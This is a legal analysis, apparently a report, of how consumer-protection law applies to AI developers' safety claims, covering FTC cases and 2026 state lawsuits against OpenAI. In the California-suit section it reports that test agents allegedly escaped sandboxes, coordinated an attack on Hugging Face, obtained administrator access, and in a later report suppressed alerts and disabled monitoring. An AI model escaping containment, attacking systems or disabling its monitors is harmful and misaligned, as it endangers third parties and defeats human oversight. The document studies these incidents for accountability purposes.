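The District of Columbia's consumer statute lets public interest organizations sue on behalf of consumers. Earth Island Institute used it against Coca-Cola without having to present a customer who had bought a bottle because of the company's recycling goals. An AI developer's safety policy is about as easy to find online as those goals were, so a nonprofit that has no chatbot subscription might be able to bring a case in the District that it could not bring in California.

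## When a safety statement is false, unproven or half true

The invented company's sales page now reads, "We tested our new model for dangerous capabilities before we released it, and found none." Suppose some people subscribe because of this sentence. It could mislead them in three ways. The company may not have run the tests before the release, it may have run tests too weak to support the reassurance, or it may have run good tests but left out that it retrained the model afterwards.

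### What the company's own records can prove

If the company released the model on May 3 and its first test log dates from May 9, the sentence is false, and no expert is needed to show it. Most claims about safety practice can be checked against records in this way. Staff rosters show whether anyone was on duty at night, and network settings show which machines could reach the internet. A government lawyer would compare these records with each dated version of the page.

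When a model gets out of a test environment, as OpenAI has said its agents did in 2026, the escape shows that the safeguards failed, but it does not on its own show that the company misdescribed them. Suppose a company says "we test on isolated machines". If the machines were isolated and a model got out through a flaw nobody knew about, the statement was true in the sense most readers would give it. If the incident report shows that an engineer connected the machines to the internet in March, the statement was false from then on. A company that promises a result, such as "our models cannot leave the test environment", cannot use the unknown flaw as a defense, because the escape itself contradicts the promise.

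### Evidence before the claim

A company can also break Section 5 with a claim that nobody can show to be false. An advertiser who makes an objective claim must already have evidence for it, which lawyers call substantiation. Readers assume that a company has some basis for its claims, so a claim without one misleads them even if it turns out to be right. If the invented company first tested its model in June and found nothing dangerous, its statement in May that the model was safe would have been correct but unsubstantiated when the company made it.

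How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. POM Wonderful needed scientific proof because its ads implied it had such proof. An advertiser who implies nothing about proof needs only a reasonable basis, but that standard can still be demanding if a false claim could hurt people.

Suppose the invented company advertises that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with making weapons. Its only evidence is a test in which the filter blocked 198 of 200 requests. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 96.4%, which would let through more than three times as many dangerous requests as advertised. The choice of requests may be a bigger problem. If staff wrote all 200 in plain English, the company has no evidence about requests in other languages or requests disguised as fiction. It could truthfully say that the filter blocked 99% of its plain-English test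 requests, but not that it blocks 99% of requests.

This rule makes a regulator's job much easier. The FTC would need experts, access to the model and a lot of time to prove that a model is dangerous. It can show that a safety claim was unsubstantiated by demanding the evidence the company had on the day it published the claim, and if the company had none, the FTC has little left to prove.

### Half-truths and silence

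A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what the speaker omits. POM, for example, advertised its favorable study without mentioning the two larger ones that followed. The invented company would be telling a half-truth if it tested one model, trained it further, and released the result as "tested". The FTC could prove the omission by comparing the version numbers in the test log and the release notes. A draft of the page with the words "an earlier version of" deleted would be stronger evidence, because the FTC could use it to show that the company understood what readers would miss.

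A company that stays silent is much harder to sue for deception. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the FTC's decision in *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray fuel on their users. The FTC's staff argued that offering a product for sale implies a basic level of safety. The Commission rejected this theory because treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". It did allow an unfairness claim based on the injuries.

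Deception law poses little risk to an AI developer that publishes nothing about its testing, but a developer that publishes even one favorable result must add whatever readers need to understand it. This gives developers a reason to publish nothing, which is an argument for requiring them to publish.

### Why good faith is usually no defense

The invented company's chief executive may sincerely believe that his staff tested the model, because the head of safety told him so. His belief does not help the company much, because Section 5 does not require intent. It helps even less under the substantiation rule, which concerns the evidence the company held, because an executive's confidence does not count as evidence.

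Good faith still matters for promises and opinions, and it can affect the outcome of a case. A regulator with limited staff has little reason to pursue a company that finds its own mistake and corrects the page within days.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

The FTC has applied these rules to companies that sell AI products, and its case against Evolv is the closest to a dispute over safety. Evolv sells Express, a walk-through scanner used at the entrances to schools and stadiums. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects.

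The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that Evolv also claimed the scanner ignored harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, was more accurate than a traditional metal detector, and cut staffing costs by 70%. The complaint alleged that Express had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing, and had sounded alarms over harmless items. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, quotes the complaint's description of the "weapons detection" label as "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanner detects only metallic objects.

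DataGuidance, a compliance news service, reports an allegation that Express had a higher sensitivity setting, which might find more weapons but also flagged personal items more often. A school could have more detection or fewer false alarms, but Evolv had advertised both. Chatbot safety filters involve the same trade-off. If the invented company measured its filter on a strict setting, then loosened it before release because users complained about refusals, the 99% figure would not describe the released product.

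Evolv settled the whole dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to ConsumerAffairs, the settlement barred false claims about the scanner's ability to detect weapons, its false alarms, its performance compared with metal detectors and its use of AI. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

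Both Republican commissioners who wrote separately supported the complaint. Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, said its first count covered "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness. Holyoak (2024) praised the case for protecting children whose safety depends partly on the scanners, but opposed the cancellation right. An AI developer that sells to schools could face similar legal claims, and perhaps a narrower remedy.

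### IntelliVision, Workado and Rytr

In December 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The company had claimed that its software performed with "zero gender or racial bias," had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and could not be fooled with a photograph or video. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for these claims, so the agency did not have to measure the bias itself to bring the charges.

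The complaint also alleged a plainer falsehood. IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, it had used images of about 100,000 people. A company can look up how many people's images it trained on, just as it can look up the date of a safety test.

The final order, in January 2025, barred IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Quartz reported that the proposed order also prohibited claims about the technology that weren't backed by "competent and reliable" testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

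A claim of "zero bias" is very hard to substantiate because a single counterexample disproves it. The same is true of "our model has no dangerous capabilities" but not of "we found none in these tests."

The FTC's case against Workado was about the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-generated content, and it ended in a consent order in August 2025. In a joint comment to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) cite it, along with the Evolv and IntelliVision cases, as an example of the agency's proper role. All three cases concerned what a company told customers its product could do.

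The agency has since become more cautious about the orders it imposes, and a company facing a new order could cite the Rytr decision to argue that the terms would slow development. That argument should be weakest against an order like IntelliVision's, which a company can obey by testing before it makes a claim or by making no claim. An order that set rules for how a developer runs its test facility would be easier to challenge.

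### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In the policy statement it proposed in July 2026, the FTC takes a much broader view of what AI companies promise. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI outputs, and the draft was almost four months late.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's draft policy statement starts from the premise that AI companies have represented, expressly and by implication, that their systems faithfully pursue users' objectives within the limits of technology and resources. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) says the evidence includes the companies' own marketing language. The FTC also relies on the nature of the product, since people use AI systems to solve problems. A user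 who asks a factual question wants a true answer even if she does not say so.

The FTC concludes that consumers reasonably expect accuracy, and that a company may deceive them by deliberately steering its system toward an objective they did not request and would not expect. Its example is a model secretly trained to distort facts in order to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices". Wanting to comply with state law does not excuse the deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" may fail, as may a single notice that later marketing obscures.

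In the FTC's view, a chatbot error caused by technical limits, such as an invented fact, does not by itself violate Section 5, though a false statement about how often such errors happen might.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7. The Commission authorized the notice by a vote of 2 to 0, and comments closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal. Even a final version would not have the force of law, so a court could reject its theory.

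### Objections to the proposal

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to legal policy, thinks the FTC has not identified a concrete misrepresentation. It points out that the major providers warn users about errors. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm outputs independently. ICLE regards a phrase such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" as close to puffery, and doubts that such broad claims outweigh specific warnings.

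This argument is a good reply to a complaint that a chatbot makes mistakes, but a weaker reply to a complaint about steering, because someone who knows that a bathroom scale is imprecise does not expect the manufacturer to have set it to read low. ICLE argues more convincingly that the FTC should be cautious about inferring expectations in a new and changing market. It also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot answers as expressive products, and that unhappy users can switch to a competitor.

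Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They object that it would make the agency a judge of truth, and compare it to a rule requiring newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer that satisfies the government. They write that a company can ordinarily correct a false claim by no longer making it. Under the proposal, they argue, it would have to redesign its system to match the FTC's idea of what it had promised, or publish a statement about its own ideology, which they consider compelled speech.

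The critics also accuse the FTC of ignoring its own standard of evidence. The draft requires companies to substantiate their claims, yet cites no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers expect. Under *Kraft*, the FTC can omit a survey only when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the ad itself, and a promise inferred from many companies' marketing at once falls far short of that test.

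Moriarty reads the draft's legal analysis more narrowly, as covering what companies say about their models but not the models' own answers. On that reading, a developer could give its chatbot any politics it liked as long as it did not represent otherwise, which would answer much of the free-speech objection. But he also thinks the draft infers so much from so little that it comes close to the theory the Commission rejected in *International Harvester*.

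### The same reasoning applied to safety

The proposal does not mention frontier safety policies, but its reasoning is hard to limit to accuracy. The three advocacy groups note that the FTC's footnotes quote Anthropic's description of Claude as trained "to be safe, accurate, and secure". If "accurate" helps create a promise to consumers, "safe" and "secure" presumably do too. Moriarty similarly extends the reasoning to privacy, data security and product recommendations that favor advertisers.

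The distinction between steering and error also applies here. A model that causes harm despite careful testing resembles a chatbot that gets a fact wrong. A company that advertises its carefulness while cutting testing to meet a release date is prioritizing an objective it has not disclosed. Under the FTC's reasoning, it would have to tell users prominently, and a sentence on the last page of its safety policy would not be enough.

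A deception case over a safety statement would usually need less inference than the accuracy theory does. Developers publish specific statements about how they test and monitor their models, so the government would not have to argue that selling a chatbot implies that it is safe. ICLE accepts that the FTC may challenge concrete, material misrepresentations in marketing and investigate whether providers honor their concrete representations. ICLE's argument about competition is also weaker for safety, because users can compare two chatbots' answers to the same question but cannot compare the companies' test facilities.

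State attorneys general have endorsed part of the reasoning too. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and 20 other attorneys general urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, arguing that it misunderstands both the technology and the relationship between federal and state law. But they agreed that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements about their models and that the companies may be legally accountable for them. They cite safety pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in footnotes to show that companies adjust what their models produce, without taking a position on whether those pages are accurate.

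It is doubtful that the current FTC would apply its reasoning to safety claims. Moriarty describes a complaint against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, that the agency referred to the Justice Department over Ferguson's dissent. Ferguson said the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public. At about the same time, Utah, Texas and Arkansas accused Snap of deceptively presenting its My AI chatbot as safe and age-appropriate when it allegedly gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from parents. If the FTC's complaint resembled theirs, Ferguson, the agency's chairman, rejected a case over safety claims even though he accepts that a company can make an implied promise of neutrality. He may have had another objection that has not been made public.

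### A test that could not have found anything

A company can also follow its own rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. On the afternoon before release, one engineer at the invented company gives the new model ten hacking tasks. The model tries each task once and fails them all. The company then publishes its sentence saying that it tested the model and found no dangerous capabilities, which is literally true.

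If the model fails all ten tasks, the company has little more reason to feel reassured than it had before the test. A model that could complete such tasks 10% of the time would still fail all ten about 35% of the time. With fifty tasks, it would fail them all only about 0.5% of the time.

"We tested" is easier to defend than "and found none", because "tested" is vague. Readers will take "found none" to mean that the test had a real chance of finding something, and the company needs evidence for that implied claim. The IntelliVision order requires "competent and reliable" testing. It binds only IntelliVision, but it indicates what the FTC would expect from other companies.

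A company accused of inadequate testing can best respond that there is no agreed standard for an adequate test. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite reviews that found persistent flaws in AI benchmarks, and they think the methods are not yet reliable enough for the government to require. They do suggest using benchmarks to substantiate claims that developers choose to make. The lack of agreed standards makes it harder for the FTC to prove that a particular test fell short, but it also gives the company a reason to describe its results modestly.

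The company's own usual practice may be the most useful standard. If a specialist team tested earlier models for three weeks and the company's policy describes that process, subscribers can reasonably assume that the new model went through it too. An email asking for "something we can call a test by Friday" would be very damaging evidence. But if the company's specialists had written down beforehand why a short test was enough, for instance because the new model was a smaller copy of one they had already tested, the short test would look like a debatable judgment rather than a sham.

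Claims about other safeguards can also be literally true but misleading. "Staff watch our tests at all hours" is true even if one contractor is responsible for 200 tests at once, and "our safety board reviews every release" is true even if the board receives a 300-page report an hour before it votes. Work schedules and email time stamps would show how much watching or reviewing was possible.

The invented company could avoid the problem by writing, "The day before release, we gave the model ten hacking tasks, and it completed none of them." A subscriber who read that would know roughly how much reassurance to take from it.

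## The 2026 lawsuits and the FTC investigation

California's lawsuit against OpenAI begins with a test that, according to the state, turned into an attack on another company. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, two months after his office announced an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. By then at least nine other states had sued OpenAI, mostly over ChatGPT's conversations with children and other vulnerable users, and the FTC was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

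### The attack on Hugging Face, as California alleges it

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has no first-hand knowledge of them.

California alleges that in July 2026, agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents coordinated their actions in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. According to OpenAI, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI announced the incident on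 July 21 and called it "unprecedented".

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases, but the state alleges that it deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. There can be a good reason to do so, since testers learn little about the worst a model can do if it refuses to try. But without those safeguards, the public's main protection is the test environment and the people monitoring it.

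The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents were later found to have gotten into informational websites, databases of code that many applications depend on, and foreign government databases that hold health information. It says a swarm of them obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

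That number is hard to interpret. "Lost control" could mean anything from an agent opening a blocked web page to one breaking into a hospital's records, and 80 failures in a few hundred tests would be much worse than 80 in a million. The state says it cannot supply the details because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications.

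### Deception, unfairness and nuisance

The complaint rests on two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's section on abating public nuisances. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office accuses the company of "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, so the case has three theories, counting public nuisance.

The fraudulent-practices theory is the deception claim, since "fraudulent" does not mean common-law fraud in this statute. The state says OpenAI's assurances about its testing were misleading to customers and the public.

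An unfairness claim does not depend on any assurance from the company, so the state can argue that running dangerous experiments without adequate containment is itself an unfair way to do business. Bonta described the rule in roughly those terms at his press conference: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

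A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers a whole community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Barmann cites the state's fear that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks. The complaint's opening account alleges only that the agents broke into particular computer systems, not that they cut off anyone's electricity. OpenAI can argue that the possibility of wider harm is not yet a nuisance. The state can reply that a community need not suffer a blackout before a court can act, and that an agent able to enter a foreign government's health database could probably enter an American one.

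A disclaimer would help OpenAI only against the deception claim. If the company had warned on every page of its website that it might lose control of its tests, few readers could say it had misled them. The same warning would help the state prove nuisance, because it would show that the company knew about the danger.

### The assurances California calls misleading

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, that it had appropriate safeguards throughout product development, that it monitored its models robustly, and that its sandboxes were strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing real-world damage. The state's summary of these assurances paraphrases OpenAI and names no document.

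Two of the state's paraphrases resemble sentences in the compliance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, two months before the attack. Those sentences, about sandboxing "by default" and continuous monitoring, are weaker than the paraphrases. If the state relies on the framework, it will have to argue that readers take away the stronger message.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking a policy that the public never saw doesn't deceive anyone, although it can show that staff knew the tests fell short of the company's standards. But if the policy is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published so that the public could trust the company to follow it, breaking it would make a public statement false.

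In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a misreading but also described the wording as "ambiguous" and said it had sought to clarify the intent. Ambiguity is a poor defense to a deception claim when one reasonable reading is false. OpenAI's concession also shows that it knew by February that outsiders understood the text as a firmer commitment than it says it intended.

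### "Constant oversight" and the five premises

California's best deception claim is probably the one based on the assurance about constant oversight. The assurance describes present practice, and OpenAI's own account of what happened in July seems to contradict it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Although an unknown flaw might excuse the escape, it would not explain how a company that watched its tests constantly missed about sixty hours of hacking by hundreds of agents.

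The state sued in its own courts, which helps it argue that OpenAI made a commercial representation. *Kasky v. Nike* binds the San Francisco judge, and under it a company's factual statements about how it makes its products can be commercial speech. OpenAI could reply that its statements were about experiments, not products on sale. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the company was testing two models, one of them unreleased. But OpenAI tests experimental models to build the ones it sells, just as Nike ran its factories to sell shoes. OpenAI would have a better argument if the assurance appeared only in a research paper or in testimony to lawmakers.

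The net impression depends on the exact words, and the state's case is more vulnerable on this point. Suppose OpenAI wrote that its test environments were "continuously monitored", and software recorded every action the agents took but no person looked at the records. The sentence would be literally true, but a reasonable reader would still expect somebody to notice an attack of that length, since the purpose of monitoring is to catch such things. If OpenAI had instead written that it "logs" its tests, that would imply only that someone could find out afterwards.

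Neither of OpenAI's frameworks contains a blanket disclaimer of legal obligation, and one would not help the company much if the challenged statement describes its present practice. OpenAI might instead point to its record of candor, since the state itself says that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But those warnings give a reader no reason to think that OpenAI's staff are not watching its models. If anything, they would make oversight seem more likely, because a company that understands a danger would presumably guard against it.

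The claim is weakest on audience and materiality. Most ChatGPT subscribers have probably never read a description of OpenAI's test environments, and the attack harmed Hugging Face, which does not appear to have relied on the assurances. The state does not have to produce a deceived subscriber, but it must show that the statement was likely to deceive members of the public. Its best evidence would come from business customers, who have a direct interest in whether OpenAI can contain an agent before they let one into their own systems. If OpenAI had answered a security questionnaire with the words "constant oversight", that would settle most of the dispute about the audience.

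The state's case that the assurance was false depends on its allegation that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, the assurance was false and the company had reason to know it. If they missed the signs, OpenAI can say that oversight existed but failed. That would be a good defense against an accusation of lying, but the Unfair Competition Law does not require a lie. The question would then be how poor oversight can get before it is no longer accurate to call it "constant".

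Later disclosures may help the state answer. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's lawyers note that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. If agents had switched off some of the monitoring in July, nobody was overseeing those tests in any sense. But the October report concerned internally deployed agents, so the state would have to show that the same thing happened in the tests it is suing over.

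Much of the case will depend on when OpenAI made each assurance. One from 2024 may have been accurate, because OpenAI was then testing weaker models that could not escape. An assurance still on its website in early July, after its engineers had seen the first signs of an escape, would be much harder to defend. To compare each statement with what OpenAI knew at the time, the state needs the incident records that it says the company has withheld. In a lawsuit, it can ask the judge to order the company to produce them.

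### OpenAI's public replies

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas.

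The first point has some merit against the unfairness and nuisance theories. If every leading developer loses control of agents in testing, OpenAI's conduct may be typical of a young industry and not unusually careless. But the point does not answer the deception theory, just as Corpay's appeal to industry practice did not answer the FTC. OpenAI's statement, as the Associated Press and CBS News quote it, does not address what the company had told the public about its testing.

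OpenAI had been franker in the summer, when, according to the Los Angeles Times, it called the attack a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents could now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It also promised "more isolated" environments for testing. The state may quote the word "more" as a sign that the old environments were not isolated enough. That would be a little unfair, since a company that improves its security after an attack has not admitted that it misdescribed its earlier security, and courts have good reason not to discourage such improvements.

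### Florida's suit over ChatGPT's marketing

Florida's case is much more like an ordinary advertising case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in Highlands County, accuses OpenAI of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe. It also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he personally directed the conduct. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of the state's deception statute.

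California makes its allegations "on information and belief", but Florida's lawyers claim personal knowledge of every public statement they cite and give the pages in footnotes. Some of the statements would be much easier to defend than others.

| Statement Florida cites | Where OpenAI made it | How it looks as a deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | A page on OpenAI's website about safety and alignment | Close to puffery unless it is part of a larger message |
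| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | LinkedIn posts and other messages to families | Strong if the protections did not work or did not exist |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | A July 2025 announcement | Objective, so OpenAI needed evidence for it |
| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm | An advertising campaign | Depends on what viewers infer about its reliability |
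| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman | Partly a boast, though it implies expert-level answers |

The teenage-safety claims are the most useful ones to compare with safety policies. They specify whom the product protects, and OpenAI directed them at parents, who are clearly consumers and care about their children's safety. According to EPIC, Florida alleges that the product nevertheless gave dangerous medical advice, helped plan killings, and gave instructions to children who were considering suicide. A single terrible conversation would not prove that the marketing was deceptive, because no reasonable parent thinks that a product is perfectly safe. A pattern that OpenAI knew about would come much closer. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing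 internal safety warnings. If those warnings exist, they would be the state's best evidence.

Florida also complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to the notice on ChatGPT's screen, which helped it in the *Walters* defamation case. But people see that notice after the advertisement has brought them to the product, and several appeals courts treat a later correction as too late. The company's better argument is that viewers would not conclude from a commercial about a family farm that ChatGPT never makes mistakes.

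As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. The study covered several companies' assistants, so the figure is not ChatGPT's error rate. The study was also about news, while the advertisements are about crops, recipes and car repairs. Under the substantiation rule, the burden would shift to OpenAI to show what evidence it had that ChatGPT could do those jobs.

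Florida's complaint cites one published policy as evidence of who controls ChatGPT. To show that the OpenAI Foundation belongs in a Florida court, the state argues that the Foundation publishes the "Model Specifications" that set requirements for developing and deploying ChatGPT. A statement that the policy creates no enforceable rights would not rebut this argument.

Florida expressly disavows any claim under federal law, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

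### Eight more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice," Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said in a statement quoted by Newsroom America.

The deception theory is that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a safe tool suited to young people without adequately disclosing the risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Because this is a claim about a half-truth, the states only have to show that OpenAI left out something that parents who heard the reassurance needed to know, not that ChatGPT is dangerous for most teenagers. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) describes allegations that the company designed ChatGPT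 to encourage emotional dependence and misled users about the risks of talking to a program that imitates human relationships.

The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by exposing residents to health and safety risks, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), and of collecting minors' personal information without adequate safeguards, according to Mint. Some of their complaints cite the cybersecurity incidents, mainly as background on how OpenAI manages risk, whereas California's suit is about the incidents themselves.

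OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that "many other AI products lack", and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter guardrails and parental controls. The reply is itself a fairly specific safety claim. "Industry-leading" is probably puffery on its own, but next to the claim that many rival products lack the same protections, it begins to resemble Papa John's comparison of its sauce with Pizza Hut's, and OpenAI would need evidence for the comparison. The admission that no system can be perfect does little as a disclaimer, since people already assume it.

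Section 230, the social-media companies' usual defense, should be less useful to OpenAI because it covers what other people post, and ChatGPT writes its own answers. OpenAI could argue that the model assembles those answers from other people's writing. That argument might have some force when ChatGPT quotes a web page, but very little when it advises a teenager, and it would not apply to OpenAI's own advertisements and promises to parents. Section 230 would be even less relevant to California's case, which concerns the conduct of agents in a laboratory.

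Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether the hacking incident violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. Earlier, a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop all tests of the kind that led to the attack until it showed it could run them in a controlled and responsible way.

### The FTC's demands for documents

On October 14, the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer.

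Most public information about the contents of the FTC's demands comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC plans to send demands to other AI organizations and to compel senior executives to testify.

Together, the requests fit a deception case. The incident reports would show what happened in the tests, and the marketing materials would show what the companies told customers about them. The marketing materials could also supply evidence on audience and materiality, the weakest points of a deception claim based on a safety policy. Executives' testimony would bear on what they intended or believed when they made promises and gave opinions.

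Once it has documents, the FTC could also use its substantiation rule to ask what evidence OpenAI had, when it described its sandboxes, that they would contain a model able to find unknown vulnerabilities. A developer whose only evidence was that no earlier model had escaped would be relying on sandboxes it had never tested against a model with that ability.

None of the states described here has sued Anthropic, so the FTC's demand may be its main legal risk for now. Investigators could compare the company's Risk Reports with internal records and check whether it disclosed noteworthy changes to its safeguards, as it has promised.

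A civil investigative demand is a request for evidence and does not mean that the agency has found a violation. Ferguson, the chairman, opposed the Snap complaint, and the agency has since set aside its order against Rytr. But Curi reports that Ferguson has echoed other officials' view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, and he co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created to deal with advanced AI. Although the FTC is willing to investigate safety incidents, it may not treat a safety policy as a promise to consumers. It might bring an unfairness case over the incidents without challenging the policies.

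### What the plaintiffs can win

| Case | Money sought | Orders sought | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Civil penalties; profits from the risky practices | Abatement of the nuisance; changes to OpenAI's business practices | Complaint filed November 16 |
| Florida | Up to $10,000 per violation; damages; disgorgement of profits | Compliance with the state statute; abatement | Motion for a temporary injunction filed September 28, still pending in mid-November |
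| The eight states | Civil penalties; damages; profits from young users who suffered harm | An end to misleading safety claims; changes for young users; in some suits, deletion of minors' data | Complaints filed October 14 |
| FTC | None yet | None yet | Document demands sent October 14 |

Florida has moved for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The injunction would restrain OpenAI before trial, so a ruling on the motion could be the first time a judge weighs any of the state claims. Barmann reports that California wants monetary damages, but the complaint's caption lists penalties and equitable relief, and the Unfair Competition Law does not authorize damages.

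Court orders in deception cases are usually modest. A judge can forbid OpenAI to misstate its oversight and perhaps require a correction, but the company can comply by deleting the claim. Such an order would not make the next test safer, except by making OpenAI choose between monitoring its tests and admitting that it does not. Nuisance and unfairness theories can support orders about the testing itself. Arkansas wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has additional safeguards. That would be an unusual remedy for a misleading advertisement, so Arkansas will need to connect it to one of its other theories.

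State penalties can be large because they apply per violation. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such users, the statutory maximum would be $200 million. California would have more trouble counting violations, because it is unclear how many people an assurance about test environments misled. Under the New Mexico court's method in the Meta case, California would have to estimate how many of its residents would have avoided OpenAI's products had they known the truth.

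The FTC has a harder time getting money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the agency uses to seek injunctions in federal court does not let it recover money for consumers. The FTC had used it that way for decades. It can still sue for consumers' losses when a company breaks one of its rules, but a false account of a model test would not obviously break any existing rule. Otherwise, it must first win an order in its own administrative process, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

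The Fifth Circuit's 2026 TurboTax decision obstructs that second route because it rejected the FTC's in-house trials of such claims. The decision binds federal courts in only three states, but a company can challenge an FTC order wherever it does business. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, could therefore go to the Fifth Circuit, as TurboTax's maker did. So in a contested case over a safety statement, the FTC might win only an injunction.

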